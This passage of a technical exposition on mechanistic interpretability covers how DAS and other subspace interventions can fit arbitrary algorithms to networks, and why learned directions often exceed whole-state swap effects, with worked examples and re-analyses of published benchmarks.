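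Each component still receives the same numbers, because $W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}Rx = W_{\text{in}}x$, so the network's outputs do not change. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) shows that this holds for any invertible $R$ in an idealised class of networks. It also proves that for almost every $R$, none of the new coordinates is a rescaled copy of an old one.

A stream of two numbers shows how this affects a swap. Let $R$ turn $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_2)$, and let a later component compute $2x_1 - x_2$. In the new coordinates, that component needs the weights 2 and −3 to produce the same output.

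| Run | Original state | Component's result | New state | Component's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1) | 5 | (4, 1) | 5 |
| Source | (0, 2) | −2 | (2, 2) | −2 |
| Base, with the first number from the source | (0, 1) | −1 | (2, 1) | 1 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but their outputs can differ when someone swaps the first number. The original swap is still possible in the new network, but there it reads the state along (1, −1) and changes it along (1, 0), which a DAS rotation cannot do.

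Real transformers allow less freedom because they normalise the stream before each component uses it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. In the example, $R$ changes the base vector's length from $\sqrt{10}$ to $\sqrt{17}$, which would change the result of the division. Rotations preserve length, so if we fold the gains into the neighbouring weights, we can rotate every matrix that touches the stream without changing what an RMSNorm transformer computes. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, describes this symmetry. Such a rotation turns one DAS unit into another, so in these models the right angles that DAS assumes do not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

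The freedom shrinks further if the gains stay where they are. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that one can then only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. With LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, all the signs have to flip together. Relabelling seven models in the permitted ways changed their output scores by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed its scores by 105.8. In a steering experiment, the relabelling preserved the effects on behaviour, but the ten top-ranked coordinates before relabelling did not overlap with the ten after it.

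"Dimension 17 holds the variable" describes one particular set of weights, and another set that behaves identically may hold the variable in dimension 203 with the opposite sign. Trained networks do favour some axes of the residual stream, but this results from how they were trained. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that an output matrix frozen during training also fixes the coordinates, because it cannot change to compensate for a rotation.

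### Parts that fix their own coordinates

The neurons inside an MLP are much less arbitrary units, because the nonlinearity is applied to each neuron separately. One can still reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, without changing the network's output.

Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of this for two different networks. If an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns the first network's states into the second's, both before and after an MLP, then every used neuron in the first has its own counterpart in the second, identical up to scale. A ReLU neuron is used if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and its output weights are not all zero. Such a neuron bends the MLP's output where it switches on, and the affine map cannot remove that bend. The proof covers ReLU and softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

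Whole attention heads match between the two networks under similar conditions, one of which is that no group of heads in one network jointly reproduces a single head in the other. The coordinates inside a head do not have to match. A head compares tokens through the dot products of query and key vectors, and these stay the same if, for example, we double every query and halve every key. More generally, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix if we adjust the keys to match. A single dimension of a query vector is therefore arbitrary, but the head's attention pattern and output are not. Yamins and Nayebi think this explains why an earlier comparison of vision transformers, which looked at coordinates of the residual stream, found no shared axes.

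A neuron that the network uses may not correspond to a variable in any proposed algorithm. But a claim about such a neuron would at least still hold when translated to another implementation of the same computation.

For an alignment, a change of coordinates matters only if it mixes different cells. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that applying any invertible map within each cell and then reordering the coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those cells, provided the alignment follows the coordinates to their new places. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve a particular one. In the equality network, we could mix neurons 1 to 4 with each other, but we have no guarantee that mixing neuron 1 with neuron 5 would preserve the abstraction.

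Their small synthetic experiment suggests that whole cells can also be compared between separately trained networks. Edits to a cell in one autoencoder carried over to four others with a normalised squared error of at most 1.2%. They did not test six more autoencoders, which had reconstructed the data too poorly.

### What makes two units separate

Zaghw and colleagues use two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to show what can go wrong when the units change. They rewrite the bits as $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 originally replaced one bit with a constant, but in the new units it means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$.

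Geiger and colleagues' theory still counts this as an intervention on a separate unit. They define units by how interventions combine, in a structure they call an intervention algebra. Interventions on different units must commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, and a later intervention on a unit must override an earlier one. The rewritten bits meet both conditions. For example, starting from $(y_1, y_2) = (1, 0)$, setting $x_1$ to 0 and $x_2$ to 1 gives (1, 1) in either order.

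Directions from separate DAS runs can overlap, in which case we cannot set them independently. For example, suppose we start from the state (1, 1) and set the components along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to zero, one after the other. We end at (−0.48, 0.36) if we begin with (1, 0), but at (0, −0.12) if we begin with (0.6, 0.8).

The conditions exclude overlapping units, but they allow more than one way to divide a state. If we ignore the order of the bits and which value of each we call 1, two separate bits can describe four states in three ways: as $x_1$ and $x_2$, as $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, or as $x_2$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Three bits can describe eight states in 840 ways, and four bits can describe sixteen states in about 54 billion.

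### Rival units and rival algorithms

A network with two neurons is enough to produce rival units for one variable. Let both neurons hold the same truth value, coded as 0 or 1, and let the network output True if neuron 1 is above 0.5. Nothing depends on neuron 2. If we swap a single rotated coordinate at an angle $\theta$ to neuron 1's axis, neuron 1 moves this fraction of the way from its base value to its source value:

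$$\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$$

The output is right on every swap if the fraction is above one half, which is true for all angles between −22.5° and 67.5°. Half of all possible directions therefore have an IIA of 100%. If we compared the number in neuron 1, which is a finer measure of the output than the True or False label, only 0° and 45° would pass.

Rival algorithms are just as easy to construct. Suppose a network's hidden state is a copy of three input bits and its output is $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_3$. One algorithm computes $V = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and then outputs $V \oplus x_3$, while another computes $W = x_2 \oplus x_3$ and then outputs $x_1 \oplus W$.

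We align the first algorithm by describing the hidden state as $(x_1 \oplus x_2,\ x_2,\ x_3)$ and treating the first coordinate as the unit. With base (1, 0, 0) and source (0, 0, 1), both original outputs are 1. Taking $V$ from the source changes the hidden state to (0, 0, 0), and the output becomes 0, as it does in the algorithm. We align the second algorithm using the coordinates $(x_2 \oplus x_3,\ x_1,\ x_3)$. Under both alignments, the network's output after the intervention matches the algorithm's for all 64 pairs of base and source inputs.

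But this layer only stores the inputs, so it has not carried out the first step of either algorithm. We introduced the exclusive or when we changed coordinates.

The same thing happens in trained networks. For example, linear maps fitted two different programs to one of Grant and colleagues' counting networks. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, which makes the general point that a network's causal abstraction need not be unique, because many algorithms can align with the same network.

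### Why any algorithm can fit

The parity example is not a special case. Sutter and colleagues proved a general theorem with five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that makes the network produce it.
4. The network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
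5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any algorithm for the task, there are invertible maps of the hidden states under which the algorithm matches the network on every swap. The algorithm is then an input-restricted abstraction of the network, with transformed variables in place of neurons.

For one layer and one unit, we can see why by numbering the inputs 1, 2, 3, and so on. Because every input has its own hidden state, the map can give the hidden state of input $n$ the new coordinates $(n, n)$, where the first number is the unit and the second is the remainder. If input 3 is the base and input 7 is the source, the swap produces (7, 3). No input's hidden state has those coordinates, so we can choose which hidden state they stand for. We choose one that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts for this swap, and the third assumption guarantees that one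 exists.

An invertible map needs a different hidden state for every such pair. There are enough hidden states because if one clearly favours an answer, so do the states very close to it. The pairs use only countably many hidden states, and the map can match the rest to the unused coordinates in any way. Unswapped runs need no adjustment because the network already solves the task.

The map in this construction is a lookup table of the answers the algorithm would give. The network provides a distinct label for each input and can produce any output.

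Most of the assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, but in practice language models seem able to output all their tokens.

### Fitting networks that cannot do the task

Even if a lookup table exists, training may not find it. To test what training finds, Sutter and colleagues replaced DAS's rotation with a reversible neural network, in which every layer has an exact inverse. Giving the network more layers, or more neurons per layer, makes the map it computes more complex.

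The first experiments used small networks trained on hierarchical equality, with 16 neurons per layer. Rotations again gave a much lower IIA for the two equality relations in the third layer than in the first. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier conclusion about where the network stores the two relations therefore holds only for linear units. In the first layer, IIA also rose as the map became wider and the unit included more dimensions.

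The same method worked on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about the task. In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy with eight dimensions per unit, compared with 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

The results for language models were more extreme. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models, and had to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The algorithm stores one variable, which records whether the names, including the missing one, come in the order ABBA, as in that sentence, or ABAB. With random weights, Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the algorithm still aligned with them after training, though less accurately.

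The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. Maps of one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model.

The theorem does not cover the random networks, because none of them solves its task, but the maps succeeded anyway. The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object in the equality task into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, since the hidden states seem to contain the first object.

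Choosing which maps to allow poses a problem called the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow all maps, they will find every variable. The theory of causal abstraction gives no rule for setting a limit between these extremes.

### Restrictions that might rule out bad fits

Geiger and colleagues treat a choice of units as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. This is fair when the researcher fixes the permitted maps in advance. For example, *MIB* found no carry variable using rotations, which counts against the hypothesis that a rotated subspace holds one. The argument is weaker when the maps are powerful, because a success is then only weak evidence about the network, and researchers can always attribute a failure, such as that of the algorithm that copies the first object,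 to the size of the map.

Researchers usually limit the choice of units by allowing only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which operations on the network are allowed as evidence. As of August 2025, the paper reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information this way. Neuroscientists who map models onto brains also disagree about which maps to allow, and some find even linear maps too permissive.

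Linear maps block most of the fits to random language models, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that some spurious fits remain. Suppose one direction in the hidden state separates inputs by some property and another direction steers the output. If the separation is clear enough, an invertible linear map can join the two directions, even if the network never uses the property to choose that output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

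They then trained a rotation followed by an invertible linear map of just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this aligned an absurd algorithm in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). In Llama-3.1-8B, it aligned the carry variable that rotations had missed. But when Sutter and colleagues removed those two dimensions, the model still solved 98.8% of two-digit additions, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly seems to need them. (Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.)

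Another safeguard is to require that an alignment generalise. In the Pythia experiments, Sutter and colleagues found that IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. The test was much easier when the training and test sentences shared names. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in something the map could have memorised, and new sentences alone may not do so. The spurious alignments in *Parasite Features* also worked on held-out examples, so testing on new examples of the same kind does not expose every bad fit.

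Comparing a trained model with a random network is an easy way to detect the worst cases. If a method scores 100% on a trained model and 100% on the same architecture with random weights, the first score is no evidence about what the model has learned. A gap between the two scores shows that the map alone did not produce the trained model's score. But the gap could still arise because the map joins two directions that the model learned for unrelated purposes, which a random network may not have.

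One could instead report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map. Researchers who trained probes to read variables from hidden states faced the same choice earlier. They proposed testing how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how compactly it describes the data. Sutter and colleagues say that the probing researchers never settled which was right. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance during training more closely than that of the complex maps did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear representations, but that they cannot justify the preference formally.

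Joshi and colleagues accept that some ambiguity will remain and ask researchers to state it. In their view, experiments identify a class of explanations that researchers cannot distinguish with the available operations. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the parity network, swaps in the layer that copies the inputs cannot distinguish the two algorithms if any change of coordinates is allowed. If a later layer has one neuron that holds $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and none that holds $x_2 \oplus x_3$, swapping single neurons there could distinguish them.

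## The effect of swapping part of a hidden state

The outcome of swapping a whole hidden state can be known in advance, but a partial swap runs the network on a hidden state that mixes two inputs. Its effect is easy to misread, because swapping a single learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the entire hidden state.

### Complete and partial cuts

If we replace the hidden states at all token positions after layer 10 with those from the source run, the network produces exactly the source run's output, because layer 11 receives no other input. The same happens after layer 3 or layer 20, so swapping the full state cannot show where a variable is.

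In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz call such a set of hidden states a complete cut. The hidden states at all positions of one layer form a complete cut if the two inputs have the same number of tokens and their positions line up. The last layer's hidden state at the last token position, which they call the readout, is also a complete cut because the model computes its next-token scores from that state alone.

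Replacing the hidden state at only some positions leaves out others that the output also depends on. For example, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B receives the base input "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source input replaces "sweet" with "vile" and "cherished" with "hated", which changes the expected next word from "great" to "terrible". After layer 2, replacing the entire hidden state at either changed word moves the answer only about half as far as replacing the whole layer, because later layers still get the other word from the base input.

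A swap can therefore leave out other positions, other dimensions of the same hidden state, or both. At the readout it can leave out only dimensions, so the effect of a partial swap is easiest to work out there.

### How the effects of the parts add up

We can measure a swap's effect by how much it raises the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. These log odds are the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. Let $T$ be the change in log odds when the whole input switches from base to source. A swap at a complete cut changes the log odds by exactly $T$.

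Write $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ for the difference between the source's hidden state and the base's. If the columns of $P$ are the directions that DAS swaps, the swapped state is

$$h' = h_b + PP^{\top}\Delta$$

This is the base state plus the part of the difference that lies along those directions. Suppose the log odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, with weights $w$. Then the effect of the whole swap splits into two terms:

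$$\underbrace{w\cdot\Delta}_{\text{whole state}} \;=\; \underbrace{w\cdot PP^{\top}\Delta}_{\text{part}} \;+\; \underbrace{w\cdot (I-PP^{\top})\Delta}_{\text{remainder}}$$

In a real network, $w$ is the gradient, the rate at which the log odds change with each number in the state. The equation then holds only to first order, because it ignores curvature. Swapping part of the state has a larger effect than swapping all of it exactly when swapping the rest alone would push the output away from the source's answer.

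Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers with output weights (3, −1). If the base state is (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 2), the difference is (1, 1).

| Run | State | Log odds of the source's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 1) | −1 | |
| Whole state from the source | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| First number from the source | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Second number from the source | (0, 2) | −2 | −1 |
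| Best single direction from the source | (1.17, 1.28) | 2.24 | 3.24 |
| The remainder of that direction from the source | (−0.17, 1.72) | −2.24 | −1.24 |

Swapping only the first number has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, because also swapping the second number reduces the effect. Swapping along a rotated direction, about (0.97, 0.23), has the largest effect. It moves the first number to 1.17, past its value in the source. Swapping whole neurons can't do this because it leaves each neuron at either its base value or its source value.

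To find the best direction, let $\theta$ be the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, and let $d$ be a direction at angle $\varphi$ from $\Delta$ towards $w$. Its effect is

$$(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta) = \|w\|\|\Delta\|\cos(\theta-\varphi)\cos\varphi = \tfrac12\|w\|\|\Delta\|\big(\cos\theta+\cos(2\varphi-\theta)\big)$$

This is largest when $\varphi$ is half of $\theta$, so the best direction lies midway between the change in the state and the output weights. The maximum is

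$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta+\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big) = \tfrac12\big(2+\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{2}\big) \approx 3.24$$

The maximum effect is $\tfrac12(1+1/\cos\theta)$ times the whole-state effect. This ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees, 3.4 at 80 degrees and 6.2 at 85 degrees. If $w$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, the whole-state effect is zero, but swapping along the best direction still has a positive effect. Critics of partial swaps attribute this case to dormant pathways in the network.

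When two inputs differ only in the variable we are studying, the network encodes that variable along (1, 1), and swapping along that direction has an effect of exactly 2. The best direction scores 3.24, but it is 32 degrees away from (1, 1), turned towards the output weights. Its score therefore does not show that it isolates the variable more cleanly than the whole state does.

The same table could also mean that the first number holds the variable and the second holds something else that changed along with it. In that case, the variable's effect really is 3, and swapping the whole state hides part of it. The arithmetic is consistent with both readings, so deciding between them requires testing pairs that differ in as little as possible.

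Experiments use one direction for many pairs, each with its own $w$ and $\Delta$. The average effect of a direction $d$ is then $d^{\top}Md$, where $M$ is the symmetric part of the average of $w\Delta^{\top}$. In the example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries sum to 2, which is the effect of swapping the whole state. The eigenvalues, 3.24 and −1.24, are the largest and smallest effects that swapping along a single direction can have. For a subspace of $k$ dimensions, the largest possible effect is the sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

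With many pairs, swapping along the best single direction can also have a smaller average effect than swapping the whole hidden state. Suppose the hidden states in one pair differ only in their first number, and the output depends only on that number, while in another pair both are true of the second number. No single direction gives the full effect for both pairs, and the best average is half the effect of swapping the whole state.

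### What the training objective rewards

The network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, and training determines where in that range the effect falls. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. In the example, if the model chooses between only two answers, swapping the whole state gives the source's answer a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31, while swapping along the best direction gives it 90% and a loss of 0.10. Training therefore moves the direction away from reproducing the source run and towards overshooting it.

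Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if a larger effect always improves it. Cross-entropy behaves almost like this until the probability is close to 1. A target-aimed objective is best at a chosen effect, as with the squared error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-T_i)^2$$

where $e_i$ is the effect of the swap on pair $i$ and $T_i$ is the effect of switching that pair's whole input. Some methods ignore the effect altogether. A difference of means, for instance, is the average state for one class of inputs minus the average state for the other.

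Choosing a direction by the size of its effect can select the wrong one. In the example, swapping along (1, 1) and swapping along the output weights (3, −1) both have an effect of 2. The squared error against a target of 2 is therefore zero for both, although the state changed only along (1, 1).

### Learned effects at the readout

To separate the network's contribution from that of the loss, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS in 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and names. For each task in each model, they trained with several losses from the same three random starting directions and measured the effects on separate test pairs. This gave 1,168 usable cases, where a case is one task in one model.

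With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole readout in 1,103 cases. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ across models. With the squared error aimed at $T$, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%. Only the loss had changed, so it must account for most of the difference. Training cross-entropy DAS for ten passes instead of one gave similar results, so unfinished training is an unlikely explanation.

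The largest effect of swapping along one direction could be predicted from the geometry. In tasks with two possible answers, the readout weights of all pairs point almost the same way, so the prediction needs only the angle between those weights and the average change in the state. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times $T$. In the 13 models that do not cap their output scores, the maximum predicted from the training pairs differed from the measured maximum by a median of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model.

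Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested whether a partial swap can exceed the whole-input effect because another variable in the input works against the swapped one. They used six number-agreement tasks, in which the subject determines either a verb ("is" or "are") or a pronoun ("himself" or "themselves"). The original pairs changed the noun as well as its number ("senators" against "minister"), so the noun might have worked against the number. They built new pairs that changed only the number. Cross-entropy DAS still had 1.20–2.14 times the whole-input effect, compared with 1.17–2.09 times on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. The new pairs cannot separate number from other features of the plural form, but the results rule out the noun, the most obvious competing variable.

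Most of the exceptions fit the same explanation. Cross-entropy failed to exceed $T$ in 28 cases where some direction could have, and 27 of them involved words such as "ever" that need a negative context. In those tasks the base answer was always "ever", which the models gave a probability of less than 1% before the swap. A swap can still raise the log odds a lot by making "ever" even less likely, but this barely lowers the cross-entropy.

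A version of the Mary-and-John task with twenty names is the real counterpart of the pairs for which no single direction works. Even the best single direction stayed below $T$ in every model. DAS with 16 dimensions exceeded $T$ in every case, so a one-dimensional test would have missed the excess.

The excess also persisted in most tests on new inputs of the same kind. On facts about cities, people and objects, DAS exceeded $T$ with held-out prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could do so. A shift that affects every example alike carries over to new examples. The excess often disappeared in harder transfers. For example, when a direction from movie reviews was tested on a different sentence template, the median effect was 0.83 times $T$. But in many of the cases where the excess disappeared, no single direction could exceed $T$ on the new inputs.

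### Learned effects inside the network

Most swaps before the readout are at partial cuts, and the comparison has to use the effect of swapping the whole state at the same site, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call $G$. A site here is one region of the sentence, such as the subject, at one layer. The swap acts on the region's last token.

In the six smallest models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than $G$ at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, by a median of $0.14\,T$. At the word "cherished" in the movie review, replacing the whole layer-10 state moved the answer by $0.09\,T$, while swapping it only along the learned direction moved it by $0.86\,T$.

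Inside the network, a squared error aimed at $T$ no longer solves the problem. A site that carries a tenth of the total effect cannot reach $T$ by passing on only what the source run computed there, so the loss rewards a direction that does more than that. The learned effects ended a median of $0.09\,T$ above $G$, close to the $0.11\,T$ for cross-entropy. When the same loss was aimed at $G$, the learned effects followed $G$ closely, with a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of zero.

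A loss aimed at $G$ will yield something near $G$, so this agreement does not confirm that $G$ is the right value. The same applies to the other losses and their targets. If the researcher can choose the size of the effect by choosing the target, the size alone is poor evidence about the network.

The geometric point is clearer in a comparison that involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz computed the difference of means and the average gradient at each site, leaving out the name tasks. Summed over all sites, swaps along these two directions had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of swapping the whole state. Swaps along the direction midway between them had 2.11 times that effect.

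Much of the excess inside the network passes through attention. A swap can change both how strongly later tokens attend to a site and what information they collect from it. The researchers reran the swaps with all later attention weights fixed at their base values. Fixing the weights removed 58% of DAS's excess, summed over all sites, but kept 90% of the whole-state effect. At "cherished" it reduced DAS from $0.86\,T$ to $0.09\,T$. At the readout it changed nothing, because the model computes no attention after that point.

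### The CausalGym ranking re-examined

These results bear on how researchers compare methods. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark of 29 tasks on English grammar for the Pythia family of language models. In one task, the inputs "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" lead to "is" and "are". A method supplies one direction, and its score is the change in log odds after a swap along it:

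$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b\mid b)}{p(y_s\mid b)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_s\mid b,s)}{p'(y_b\mid b,s)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the answers for the base $b$ and the source $s$, and $p'$ is the model's probability after the swap. The benchmark takes each method's best region at every layer and averages over layers.

Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS might owe some of its score to its flexibility. They therefore replaced the answers with arbitrary words, for example "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she", and subtracted the score on this control task. They call the result selectivity. These are the averages for the 410-million-parameter model:

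| What the swap replaces | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 10.24 | 3.96 |
| Whole hidden state | 4.16 | 4.45 |
| Linear probe's direction | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| Difference of means | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| First principal component | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Selectivity can exceed the score because a swap sometimes moves the control answers the wrong way. A lead of 6 in log odds means the odds are about 400 times as high. Arora and colleagues attributed much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training. They reported the whole-state swap only in an appendix, where they called it "significantly more expressive" than the methods they tested. It was the least restricted swap in the benchmark, but it scored less than half as much as a swap along one direction.

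In their re-analysis, Tanyel and Ayvaz divided every published score by the whole-state score for the same task and model size. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes, and DAS scored higher than the whole state in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size.

They also found an error in the released code, which passes the token positions of the base and the source in the wrong order. In 19 of the 29 tasks, this often makes the swap read the wrong token. Correcting the order on those tasks, in the five model sizes they re-ran, raised the difference-of-means score from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS still scored much higher, at 1.9–3.7 times the whole-state score. The error therefore explains part of DAS's lead over the simpler methods, but not its lead over the whole-state swap.

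A better choice of where to intervene does not explain DAS's lead. They rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and found that the whole-state swap had about as large an effect at the regions where DAS did best as at its own best regions.

In one case, the excess is misleading about where the model holds its information. The task asks whether "any" or "some" should follow a sentence such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown". In the one-billion-parameter model, swapping the whole state has the largest effect at "No" up to layer 3, then at "that", then at "has", and from layer 9 at the main verb. This matches the path Arora and colleagues described. But the best site for DAS remains at "No" until layer 8. From layer 6 onwards, its effect there is 1.1–1.4 times $T$, compared with at most 0.06 for the whole state.

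A score can exceed the whole-state effect by chance. A sentiment direction that another group published in 2024 had 109.8% of the effect of a complete cut. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran that group's code on the same model and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%. The interval includes 100%, and there were only a few dozen test prompts, so the published excess could be noise.

### Why accuracy can hide the excess

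IIA counts matching answers but does not measure the margin of each match. In the two-number example, swapping the whole state brings the log odds of the source's answer to 1, and swapping along the best direction brings them to 2.24. Both values are above zero, so both swaps count equally as matches despite the difference of 1.24.

Now suppose the second number is larger by 2 in both states, so the base is (0, 3) and the source is (1, 4). The log odds are −3 on the base and −1 on the source, so the network gets the source input wrong. The whole-state swap reproduces that mistake and fails. A swap along the best direction gives log odds of 0.24 and counts as a success. The excess is the same as before, but here it raises IIA above the network's accuracy.

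Both situations occur in practice. At the readout, DAS had significantly higher accuracy than the whole-state swap in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded $T$. In another 317 of the 1,103, both methods got every test pair right, so DAS could not have had higher accuracy. Inside the network, DAS had significantly higher accuracy at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where it had the larger effect. Two units with the same IIA can therefore depend to very different degrees on what the objective added.

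### Reporting a learned effect

Control tasks such as CausalGym's ask whether a method does better on real labels than on arbitrary ones, but they don't say how much the network itself does at a given site. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check with three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site in its best context. This is the effect of swapping the state alone, or what it adds to a swap of one other region in the same layer, whichever is larger. At a complete cut, it equals $T$.
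2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it by itself as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

The second region in step 1 makes the comparison harder for the learned direction to beat, because some information only affects the output in combination. In every case, the researcher should also repeat the learned swap with attention frozen. For the movie review, the check gives these values as multiples of $T$:

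| Site | DAS effect | Whole-state effect, best context | Ratio | DAS effect with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | – | 0.01 |

At "sweet", the learned effect does not exceed what the state passes on. At "cherished", most of the learned effect is beyond what the state passes on, and this excess depends on attention. The second "I" falls under the third step, as do 4,300 of the 18,221 sites. Most effects at these sites were small, with a median of $0.04\,T$.

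The check needs no gradients. For each test pair at a site, it requires at most five runs with a swap, plus the runs used to choose the context. It does not establish whether a direction belongs to the variable. A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a method, because swapping a direction alone may miss an effect that the site has only in combination with another region.

### Where the first-order argument fails

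The arithmetic assumes that the output responds almost linearly to the state. This is a good approximation at the readout in most models. The first-order estimate of the whole-state effect differed from $T$ by a median of 0.05–3.8%. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which passes its output scores through a curve that flattens large values. In that model, the best direction exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after the researchers removed the curve.

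Inside the network, the approximation is much less reliable. DAS exceeded the first-order maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, and the predicted excess ranked the sites only moderately well. The explanation that the remainder must have an opposing effect depends on the approximation, but the comparison between $e$ and $G$ does not, because both are measured effects.

Additivity fails badly in the hand-built equality network. In the earlier example, taking either neurons 1–4 or neurons 5–8 from the source changes the answer from False to True, but taking all eight has almost no effect and leaves the answer False. This happens because the network compares the two pairs, and the comparison is not linear.

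Whole-state swaps are a sensible yardstick for partial swaps when the algorithm predicts the source's own answer, as it does in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. In the equality network, however, the algorithm predicts True after a swap of one variable, and neither input produces that answer. With a correct alignment, swapping part of the state should then have a larger effect than swapping all of it. The same applies to the *MIB* task that swaps the position of the correct option but keeps the base's letters, so dividing by the whole-state effect there would penalise a correct alignment.

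Additivity also requires the parts to be orthogonal, so it applies to DAS, probes and differences of means, but not to SAE features or non-linear units. For the last two, one can still compare the effect of swapping the part with the effect of swapping the whole state.

Deleting part of a hidden state needs separate tests from swapping it, though one study of deletion found a similar result. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that refuse different kinds of request, such as harmful or deceptive ones. They estimated a two-dimensional subspace for each kind and removed it from the hidden state. This often changed the model's tendency to refuse other kinds of request about as much as it changed refusal of the targeted kind. The side effects tended to be larger when the removed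 subspace was closer to the directions most correlated with the decision to refuse or comply. A direction near the output can therefore have a large effect without being specific to the behaviour it is named after.

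## Mixed hidden states and pathways the network does not normally use

A partial swap builds a hidden state from parts of two runs, and the result may be a state that no input produces. This never happens in the hand-built equality network. Its first hidden layer keeps the two pairs of objects in separate cells, and any first pair can occur with any second pair, so swapping one cell always gives the state of some third input. In the AND network whose neurons each carry a trace of the other input, the failed swap produced (0.45, 0.5), a state that no input produces.

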